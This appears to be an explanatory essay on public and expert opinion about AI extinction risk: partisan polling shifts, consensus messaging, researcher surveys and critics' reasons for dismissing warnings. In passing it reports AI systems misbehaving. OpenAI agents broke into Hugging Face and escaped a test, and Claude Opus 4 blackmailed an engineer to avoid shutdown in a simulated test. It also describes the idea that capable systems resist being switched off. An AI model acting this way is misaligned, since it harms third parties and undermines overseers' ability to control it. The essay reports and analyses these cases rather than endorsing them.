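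The liberals' change of mind can't have been a response to the posts. YouGov had published its figures by 15 September, so most or all of its interviews took place before the posts. The ABC/Post/Ipsos poll a month later found a gap of 16 points, about the same as YouGov's 17, which would suggest that the posts did not widen the gap.

Politico's poll suggests otherwise. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, presented it as near agreement between left and right, and the same share of each side, 17%, did think AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. On the wider measure in the table, the gap was 11 points. On the left, 43% saw a significant risk or near certainty, compared with 34% on the right. If that category is roughly equivalent to "high risk" in October, the left had hardly moved by then, from 43% to 40%, while the right had dropped from 34% to 24%. A successful cue from a Republican president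 would produce a fall among Republicans alone. But the categories may not be comparable, because Politico's respondents could choose between "significant" and "almost certain", and "high" may be a stronger word than "significant".

The best evidence that party loyalty affects opinion on AI comes from questions about the pace of development. In a YouGov (2026) poll from late May and early June, Republicans were nearly as likely as Democrats to say AI was advancing too quickly. The Associated Press and NORC later asked a similar question in a survey published on 8 October in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said too fast, a gap of more than 20 points. Democrats had barely moved, so nearly all of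 the new gap came from Republicans. Trump had argued against slowing down, which gave his supporters a clear position to adopt. However, different pollsters ran the two surveys, and Republicans had also heard a month of campaign advertising and statements from Jensen Huang.

The president seems to have changed few Republicans' minds about regulating AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found in February and March that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate it. The president spent part of September mocking the idea, but in the October poll, which used similar wording, the figures were 80% and 54%. AP and NORC also found that most people in both parties thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control.

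One reason may be that Republican leaders disagreed in public. More than a dozen Republican members of Congress told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). A voter who hears Trump say "hoax" and Ted Cruz say "scary as hell" can follow either and remain loyal to the party. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* claims that these voters prefer candidates who would regulate AI companies, and agree more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Republican senator Josh Hawley than with those by investor Marc Andreessen. The institute campaigns on the issue and may have chosen statements that favored its position, but its result agrees with the independent polls on regulation.

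Republicans also differ in how much they trust Trump on AI. In the October poll, 80% of MAGA Republicans approved of his handling of it, compared with 49% of other Republicans. If his posts changed minds about extinction, the change should be mostly among MAGA Republicans, who in March had been among the voters most worried about AI taking control. Fox News could test this by asking its March question again. If worry fell sharply among MAGA supporters but held steady among other Republicans, it would be hard to attribute the difference to data centers, jobs or differences between pollsters.

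### Designs that could settle it

Politico may already have data that partly answers this. Its interviews ran from Sunday to Tuesday and the posts appeared on Monday, so it could compare Trump voters who answered before the posts with those who answered after. The comparison would be crude. If 700 Trump voters took part and half answered before the posts, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about seven points, and people who answer a survey on its first day may differ from those who answer on its last. Re-interviewing the same people would be better. Pew and Ipsos both run standing panels, so either could check whether the Republicans who were calm in October had been worried in June, or whether the worried ones had stopped calling themselves Republicans.

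Neither method separates the effect of the posts from that of everything else that happened that week. To do that, researchers would have to show every participant a warning and then randomly add Trump's reply, the same reply from an unnamed official, or no reply. If Republicans changed their views more after Trump's reply than after the official's, the cue would have had an effect. The experiment would probably understate the posts' effect in September, because many participants, including those shown no reply, would already know Trump's view and answer with it in mind.

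Even a clear result wouldn't show whether Republicans followed Trump out of loyalty or because they took his word as evidence. The economist Michael Thaler devised a way to tell these apart. Participants guess a number, such as a crime rate, choosing a guess they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. A source then tells them that the guess is too high or that it is too low, but they don't know whether this source always tells the truth or always lies. Since they thought both directions equally likely, the message gives them no information about the source's honesty. A careful reasoner's opinion of the source therefore shouldn't change, whichever people they already trust. Thaler found that Americans nevertheless thought a source more honest when its message favored their party, which is good evidence that people engage in motivated reasoning about politics.

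The method needs a question with a known answer, and the chance of extinction doesn't have one. Researchers could use it on related facts, such as how many AI researchers gave extinction at least a 10% chance in a particular survey, or how often a model broke out of its test environment. Paying people for correct answers has the same limitation. In earlier research, small payments cut the difference between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions by more than half, so some of the difference had come from people supporting their party rather than saying what they believed.

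*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* describes a registered experiment in which participants would think about AI in terms of different identities, one of them economic, and then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with AI's economic and social consequences. It would test whether the identity people have in mind changes what they care about, without involving any politician. Fieldwork was due to run from 21 August to 1 November 2026, and participants were to report what they expected from AI before the researchers assigned them to a group. If recruitment was spread evenly over those weeks, their answers to identically worded questions would also show what people expected before and after Trump's posts.

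## What the public is told about expert agreement

People who can't judge a warning themselves, and don't trust the person giving it, can still ask what most experts think. *Consensus messaging* tries to change people's beliefs by telling them what share of experts agree with a claim. The best-known example is the statement that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. Both sides of the AI debate make similar appeals, although AI researchers agree on much less than climate scientists do.

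### The gateway belief model

In 2015 the psychologist Sander van der Linden and three colleagues proposed an explanation of how such messages work, which they called the gateway belief model. Suppose a woman thinks that about 60% of climate scientists blame humans for global warming. According to the model, a consensus message changes her mind in stages:

1. She reads that the true figure is 97% and raises her estimate of how far scientists agree.
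2. Because so many scientists agree, she becomes more confident that humans are changing the climate, and she worries more about it.
3. Because she is more confident and more worried, she becomes more willing to support government action.

The message contains no evidence about the climate or argument for any policy, so the other changes follow from the change in her belief about scientists.

In 2022 Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on climate change and other disputed science. A single message that scientists agree on a claim raised people's estimates of that agreement by about 0.55 standard deviations, but their belief in the claim by only 0.12.

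People also seem to learn about the scientists themselves from messages about consensus. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024) reports an experiment on a nationally representative sample of 2,545 Americans. Telling people about the consensus improved their opinion of climate scientists, especially of their skill, and this improvement accounted for up to about 40% of the message's effect on belief in human-caused climate change. Two more messages about the scientists raised that belief further. It makes sense to think people more skilled when they reach the same answer, so a message that AI researchers' estimates run from 0% to 100% might make those researchers look less skilled, whatever it did to belief in the risk.

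Dan Kahan, who developed the theory of cultural cognition, disputed the model in 2017 after reanalysing van der Linden's data. People who had seen the message gave higher estimates of scientific agreement, but they were not significantly more likely than the control group to believe in climate change or support action. The experiment may have been too small to detect a difference, since with about 1,100 participants it would miss an effect of 0.12 roughly half the time. When van der Linden and two colleagues repeated it in 2019 with more than 6,000 Americans, they reported the same chain of effects, with small changes in people's own beliefs.

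The order of the stages is harder to establish. Researchers can randomly assign the message people see, but not what they believe about scientists. Someone who becomes more worried for another reason might report more agreement among scientists because it fits their worry. Strong partisans seem to respond less to consensus messages, and some people resent being told that a question is settled.

### Surveys of AI researchers

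A message about expert consensus on AI needs at least a figure for what experts think, and most such figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. The answers Kauk summarised come from its 2023 survey, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026.

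Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article, reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals, and that 2,052 of them, about 10%, replied. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. Respondents' median estimate of the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" had risen from 5% to 10%, and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

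O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) deliberately avoided probabilities in *What are AI researchers worried about?* In the summer of 2024 they asked people who had published AI papers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. Another 4% named alignment and control, which many people would count as part of the same worry as existential risk. The team concludes that AI researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology. This is compatible with the other survey, because someone can put extinction at 10% and still worry more about fraud that is already happening. A journalist could truthfully report either that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk of catastrophe or that hardly any of them name it as their main worry.

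Each group criticises the other's method. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers to forecast treats them as having special access to the future and hides how uncertain they are. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace answers that her survey is methodologically stronger, with a response rate of 15% in 2023 against 4% for theirs. O'Donovan and colleagues put their own rate at 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey out of 99,516 invited. The 4% figure counts only the 4,260 whose answers were analysed.

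At least 85% of the people invited to each survey didn't reply. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions took the perspective of people who fear extinction. If many sceptics did the same, the published median is too high. But AI Impacts thinks its newest survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. The median is too low if those researchers worry more than professors do.

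Several smaller surveys are more recent, and they asked about different events:

- *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds.
- Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a standing panel of experts.
- Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes a poll by the news site Cybernews, the only one in the table below that interviewed people within a few weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation.
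- Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet's questions to Nordic researchers.

| Survey | Asked | Respondents | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2,778 (1,321 for this question) | extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, via Portfolio | December 2024 | 1,580 | the same | median 10%, mean 18.3% |
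| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | late 2025 | 272 | a catastrophe by 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | over 10% for each of 18 risks out of 24 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | expert panel | by 2100, AI kills over 10% of people within five years | median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Cybernews, via Alliancy | 1–9 October 2026 | 103 | a catastrophe caused by AI this century | over four in ten gave at least 10% |
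| Svenska Dagbladet, via Omni | 2026 | 50 | extinction or comparable loss of control before 2050 | from low to 60–80% |

The 10% figure appears in four rows and means something different in each. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the smallest death toll that the Delphi study counts as a catastrophe, and the study also counts a large enough financial loss. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports Geoffrey Hinton's 10% estimate for the death of all humans, and soon afterwards reports that the Delphi study found "a 10 per cent chance" of catastrophic harm. The article states the lower threshold, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that 270 experts agreed with Hinton.

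Survey results can also be misworded before journalists report them. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the world matched a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%, but the institute's report presented this as the probability of the scenario. The institute corrected the error after a critic objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

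### Whose opinion counts

Even the 97% figure for climate depended on a choice about which papers to count. A well-known study behind it classified nearly 12,000 abstracts of climate papers and left out the two thirds that took no position on the cause of warming. That was defensible, since papers on other climate questions needn't discuss the cause. Climate scientists study the causes of warming professionally, but no established profession studies whether AI will kill everyone, so it is harder to decide whose views to count on AI risk.

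Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. A campaigner who counted only safety researchers could report a near-consensus that the risks are not overstated. But the sample included only about ten safety researchers. Field had met most of them through an AI safety fellowship, and people who think the risk is overstated seldom choose that career.

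O'Donovan and colleagues sampled more broadly, from everyone who had posted a paper in certain AI categories of an online archive. This included social scientists who study AI and scientists who only use it. These people are less likely to have chosen their subject out of fear of AI, but many have probably thought little about extinction.

Company insiders are a third possible group. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about 50%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article, reports that Palisade calls the sample unrepresentative, because it found people through its own contacts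 and those who agreed to talk were mostly people with something to say.

The smallest group of experts anyone cites has three members. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that three scientists shared a Turing Award for the research that started modern AI. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are outspoken about the danger, and Yann LeCun dismisses it. With a group this small, "two thirds of the most decorated scientists" would become one third if Hinton or Bengio changed his mind, though the phrase sounds like a survey result.

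### Signed statements

A statement with famous signatures is easier to report than a survey, and people often treat the two as the same kind of evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* claims "a broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI is a significant threat. It cites the 2023 statement on extinction risk and a survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. But 62% of those researchers gave a lower figure or none. The claim can hold only if "significant" includes risks well below 10%. That is a reasonable use of the word when the outcome is extinction, but it needs to be stated.

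The number of signatures on a statement shows how many people were willing to sign it, not what share of the field agrees. More than 300 AI scientists signed the 2023 statement, according to *If Anyone Builds It*. O'Donovan and colleagues counted 165,226 people who wrote AI papers over about four years, so the signatories amount to roughly one in 550. The rest didn't necessarily disagree, since nobody asked most of them.

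Agreement with a general statement about AI risk can also reveal little about how concerned someone is. A researcher who put the risk of extinction at 1% could sign the 2023 statement as sincerely as one who put it at 90%. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, so each side of the debate could cite them as support.

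In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely, along with strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Prince Harry, so the signatures were better evidence of a broad coalition than of scientific opinion. Expert opinion in the surveys is so scattered that such a consensus is unlikely soon, and the ban would stay in force. A sceptic could instead propose that governments leave AI alone until scientists agree it is dangerous, and the same disagreement would then prevent any regulation. Expert disagreement doesn't settle whether AI should be banned or left alone, but under either proposal it favours whoever decides which policy applies in the meantime.

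### One set of answers, several headlines

Suppose that 20 researchers give these estimates of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, in per cent:

0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 20, 25, 30, 50, 60, 80

I made these numbers up, but they resemble the 2023 results, with a median of 5%, a mean of 16% and 45% of researchers at 10% or more. Every sentence in the table is true of them.

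| Sentence | How it follows | Likely impression |
|---|---|---|
| The median researcher puts the risk at 5% | the tenth and eleventh answers are both 5 | the risk is small |
| Most researchers put the risk at 5% or less | 11 of 20 | experts aren't very worried |
| Nearly half of researchers see at least a 10% risk | 9 of 20 | many experts are alarmed |
| On average, researchers put the risk at 16% | 320 divided by 20 | the risk is about one in six |
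| One researcher in four sees at least a 25% risk | 5 of 20 | a large minority expects disaster |

The sentences leave different impressions because each omits something different. A listener who hears only the median doesn't learn that three of the 20 think disaster at least as likely as not. Someone who hears that nearly half see "at least a 10% risk" isn't told that eight researchers gave 3% or less. That listener may also imagine that the nine who make up "nearly half" gave much more than 10%, though three of them gave exactly 10%. The mean depends heavily on the three highest answers, which contribute 190 of the 320 points.

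Reporters also confuse the median with the mean. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* called the 2023 survey's median of 5% the "mean" prediction, although the mean was more than three times as high.

Changes over time are just as easy to misread. If two of the researchers who said 5% said 10% the following year, the median would double to 10%, while the mean would rise only from 16% to 16.5%. Something similar may have happened between the real surveys, where the median doubled and the mean rose by about two points. People favour round numbers, so the median can jump from one to the next even when few people have changed their minds. "Experts' fear of extinction doubles" and "experts' average estimate barely moves" would both be accurate headlines for the newest survey.

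### Why the experts disagree

Field found that his respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, and thought that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always switch them off. People in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Those who saw it as a tool knew fewer terms from safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek the same things along the way, such as staying switched on.

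Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from real disagreement. His evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the view that risks are overstated was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation may also be reversed, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about safety. When Field randomly assigned respondents to read short texts, including warnings, their views hardly changed, but a few minutes' reading is a weak test and only 87 people reached that stage.

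Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse transcripts of 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show that has hosted many AI researchers. Two models independently broke each guest's arguments into premises, and a third combined their results. Each premise was a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. The models then compared every optimistic argument about extinction risk with every pessimistic one, over 9,000 pairs, to find the premises on which the two sides contradicted each other. A *root* disagreement is one that would remain even if the two sides resolved all the others.

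| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements about extinction | Share expected from how often speakers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements are about causes and forecasts, and about a ninth are about values. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

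The result is limited because one host chose all the guests and the 9,000 pairs come from only 193 arguments. Language models may also detect conflicting forecasts more easily than conflicting values that neither speaker mentions, although Koçak and colleagues had the models fill in unstated premises to reduce this problem. An earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months also found that they disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and hardly any of them changed their minds.

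Facts alone may not settle the argument. Experts on both sides know that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but they disagree about what it implies for more capable systems. Most participants in the Engagious dial tests hadn't heard of the attack. A fact can persuade people who don't know it, but they may then divide over its implications as the experts have. A message that explains why an escape from a test makes later disasters more or less likely addresses the actual dispute.

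Consensus messages let people who can't follow the causal argument adopt the experts' conclusion instead. This works in climate science because the experts agree about the cause, but experts disagree about the causes and forecasts of extinction from AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares think disagreement among AI experts should worry people. In most fields, they argue, experts who still dispute the basics know too little to build anything dangerous, but AI companies can grow powerful systems without understanding them. This is a good reply to anyone who finds the disagreement reassuring, but it is weaker as evidence that AI will cause extinction, because researchers who don't understand their own systems could also be wrong about how dangerous those systems will become.

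### Testing consensus messages about AI

The closest experiments concern socially beneficial AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), published in *Science Communication*, reports two preregistered experiments, with plans fixed in advance. Messages about scientific consensus led people to perceive more agreement. This made them more hopeful and more favourable towards AI, which in turn raised their support for AI research and their willingness to spread the word. Beliefs accounted for more of the effect among people who doubted that scientists could work together effectively, while hope accounted for more among people who trusted them to.

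These are the stages of the gateway model, but the effects on support were indirect, which is the kind of evidence Kahan found unconvincing in the climate studies. The experiments also can't show how people would respond to a consensus about danger. People might feel worried instead of hopeful, and the worry might make them avoid the subject instead of telling others about it.

In the AI Impacts test of arguments for AI risk, the appeal to expert opinion did worst at raising readers' estimates of the risk. That may have been chance, but the readers' starting estimates also give a reason to expect it. Their median estimate before they saw any argument was 11%, whereas the median researcher in the 2023 survey gave 5%. A reader who starts at 11% and learns that experts say 5% has good reason to lower the estimate. A message about expert consensus can raise concern only if people underestimate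 how concerned the experts are, and many people don't underestimate experts' concern about extinction.

The public does seem to underestimate the risk of smaller AI disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62% and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) at 70%, but the median member of the public put it at only 35%. Accurately telling people what experts think about this risk could plausibly raise their concern.

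Researchers also agree more about some measures than about the probability of extinction. In the newest AI Impacts survey, 72% wanted more or much more research on AI safety. They were divided on speed, with 34% most optimistic about faster development worldwide, 34% about slower development and 29% about the current pace. A campaigner could honestly cite a consensus for more safety research, but not for a slowdown.

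Expert estimates of the risk vary widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of the newest survey as 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field "can't agree on anything." That slightly overstates the disagreement, since about three quarters of the researchers surveyed put the risk at 1% or more. One of Hanania's readers argued that a 2% risk of extinction and a 17% risk call for much the same policy. On that view, the researchers agree enough to justify action, even though their estimates differ greatly.

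A reporter could fit the quartiles into one sentence: "A quarter of the researchers who replied put the risk at 1% or less, a quarter put it at 25% or more, and the rest fell in between." Telling the public how uncertain a number is needn't do much harm. An AI Impacts blog post summarizing research on this concludes that it makes people less confident in the number, "as it should". The quartiles still leave out people like Dietterich, and the group in Svenska Dagbladet's survey who said that nobody knows enough to give an estimate.

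People who ask a chatbot for the odds may never learn how widely researchers disagree. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 100%. The models probably agree because they learned from much of the same text, so their answers are far from independent. But someone who gets roughly 10% from three chatbots could easily conclude that the experts agree.

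## Reasons given for dismissing warnings

Experts who disagree about extinction mostly disagree about causes and forecasts, but much of the public argument is about the people who warn of it. Critics commonly give six reasons for dismissing what they say. None is an argument that AI can't kill everyone, so a critic's reason can be true even if the danger is real. Still, some of the reasons can help a listener who has no time to weigh the arguments.

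### Marketing and regulatory capture

Some critics think warnings help to sell AI. They reason that a technology able to end civilisation must be very powerful, that investors and customers pay for power, and that AI companies therefore gain by frightening people. Serazio (2026), who chairs the communication department at Boston College, jokes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. He thinks the risks can be real and the warnings can still help sell shares, whether or not anyone intends it.

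In the spring of 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI accused a rival company, Anthropic, of "fear-based marketing" for limiting access to Mythos, a cybersecurity tool that Anthropic considered too powerful for wider release. Soon afterwards, OpenAI released its own security tool and restricted access to it too.

The best reply to the claim that executives warn about AI to make money is that fear seems to be bad for business. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* cites a March 2026 NBC poll in which 57% of respondents said the risks of AI weren't worth the potential benefits. The investor Gavin Baker has blamed Dario Amodei for the public's low opinion of AI, which Baker thinks has fed opposition to data centres. But a warning could put off customers and still impress investors, because the two groups have different reasons to care about how powerful the technology is.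 Comparing sales and share prices before and after prominent warnings would show which effect is larger. Internal messages in which executives planned a warning to raise money would be better evidence of motive.

When Anthropic registered to sell shares, it also warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and it gave 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The warning is weak evidence of either salesmanship or sincerity, because the law requires companies to disclose risks, and a company that lists a remote danger is harder to sue for hiding it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, as saying long lists are common. Still, few if any companies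 have told investors that their technology might cause human extinction, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, devoted only about 38 pages to risks.

In October 2025, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025). According to Fortune (2026), the supposed strategy is to frighten the government into passing strict rules that Anthropic can easily follow but start-ups and makers of open-source models can't afford to, which drives them out of the market.

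Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, replied that Anthropic had backed SB 53, a Californian law that exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption, and Amodei pointed out that tens of thousands of start-ups are Anthropic customers. However, Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute how well such thresholds protect them. The exemption also doesn't help Anthropic's large competitors. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, argues that Anthropic's real worry is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the company.

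If Sacks is right, Anthropic should support rules that cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic, and oppose rules that do the reverse. Someone could check this by estimating what each bill it has lobbied on would cost every developer. SB 53 doesn't fit the accusation neatly, because it burdens only the largest companies, including Anthropic. Restrictions on open-weight models would fit much better. The accusation can't explain the warnings from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, because the policies they ask for would stop Anthropic's main work.

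### Distraction from present harms

Philip Ball accepts that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger acted in good faith, but complains that their claims draw attention away from fraud, deepfakes and copyright violation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Torben Swoboda and six colleagues, sets out this argument. It holds that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing today because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate while arguing for self-regulation, and focuses companies and politicians on the future.

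Swoboda and his colleagues doubt the first step, that worry about AI risk attracts investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT would explain both the funding and the worry. More investment could also pay for work on present problems. One of the seven works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, so they are not entirely neutral, but readers can check their reasoning.

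The distraction claim can also be partly tested. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep differences in style from affecting the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

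The table gives the effect of reading about existential risks, compared with reading nothing.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked this way | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked this way | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
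| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

The judgements of significance take into account that Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. Reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing extinction, and if anything slightly more capable of causing present harm. The only sign that it distracted them from present harm is the fall of 0.42 in the second study. Perhaps bias looked less serious to people who had just read about extinction. But the third study found a small change in the other direction, which deserves more weight because the study was larger and its participants rated every statement instead of one chosen at random.

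People in all groups of the third study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but they rated the two about equal in impact, so this isn't quite the same as worrying more about immediate harms.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments tested opinions after a single reading, but many critics worry about institutions. Survey respondents can rate both existential and immediate dangers as highly as they like, while legislators have limited time to divide between bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists funding, expertise and regulators' attention among the questions the experiments leave open. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a British House of Lords committee said that exaggerated fears about threats to human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues such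 as cyber attacks and disinformation.

There is a little evidence on institutions. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that a focus on catastrophe has shaped the safety frameworks that leading AI developers publish. It names Nvidia's framework as one of two exceptions because it also covers "unlawful discrimination at scale". This supports the critics, unless the other companies deal with discrimination in other documents. However, Arvind Narayanan, who used to make the distraction argument, now says he was wrong about both policy and public opinion. He thinks people worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, although they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

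Researchers could test this better by comparing the year before September 2026 with the year after. They could count hearings, bills, regulators' staff and research grants on deepfakes, bias and fraud, both in the United States and in countries where extinction got less attention. If work on present harms shrank only where extinction became a political subject, critics like Ball would have good evidence. If work on present harms and work on extinction both grew, that would suggest that alarm about AI increases the total amount of work on its risks.

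Even if warnings about extinction distract from AI's present harms, that would be a reason to talk about extinction less, but it wouldn't be evidence that extinction is less likely. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. The answer matters to Price's own field, since he used to direct a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, but critics who want present harms regulated still need to explain why the two compete.

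### Science fiction and religion

One reason given for dismissing warnings about AI is that the fear comes from fiction. Ball's *Prospect* essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI* traces the present fear back through Karel Čapek's 1920 play *RUR* to *Frankenstein*, and forward to the *Terminator* films. In *RUR*, artificial workers made on an assembly line rebel and wipe out humanity. People who dismiss warnings for this reason assume both that the fear comes from stories and that such a fear has no evidence behind it.

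Dismissing warnings about AI as science fiction assumes that the ideas come from fiction and that what happens in fiction doesn't happen in reality. The first assumption is partly right. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports that the experts interviewed mostly thought the dominant ideas about AI came from science fiction. The second is wrong, since H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, about three decades before they were built. A story can make an event seem more probable than it is, because vivid things come to mind easily, so people whose p(doom), or estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, is mainly a feeling should probably lower it. But the argument for the danger doesn't depend on a story. One step in it, instrumental convergence, implies that a capable system may resist being switched off, which researchers can test.

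Wilcox complains of Amodei's "sci-fi warnings" but cites a result that weakens his complaint, without noticing that it does. To show that Anthropic is irresponsible, he reports that its model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs of an extreme simulated shutdown test. Blackmailing people to avoid being switched off is very close to what the science-fiction warnings described, although the test was contrived. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a similar point about the Hugging Face attack. She says OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left a route to the internet, and that its staff could have stopped the model at any time if they had been paying attention.

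Other critics compare the warnings to religion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* recounts that in 2023 the Washington Post quoted critics who said the claims "sound closer to a religion than research". The comparison seems more popular with journalists than with researchers. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, one speaker called talk of doom a religion-like error, two blamed fiction for the fear, and one attributed it to men's anxiety about their status.

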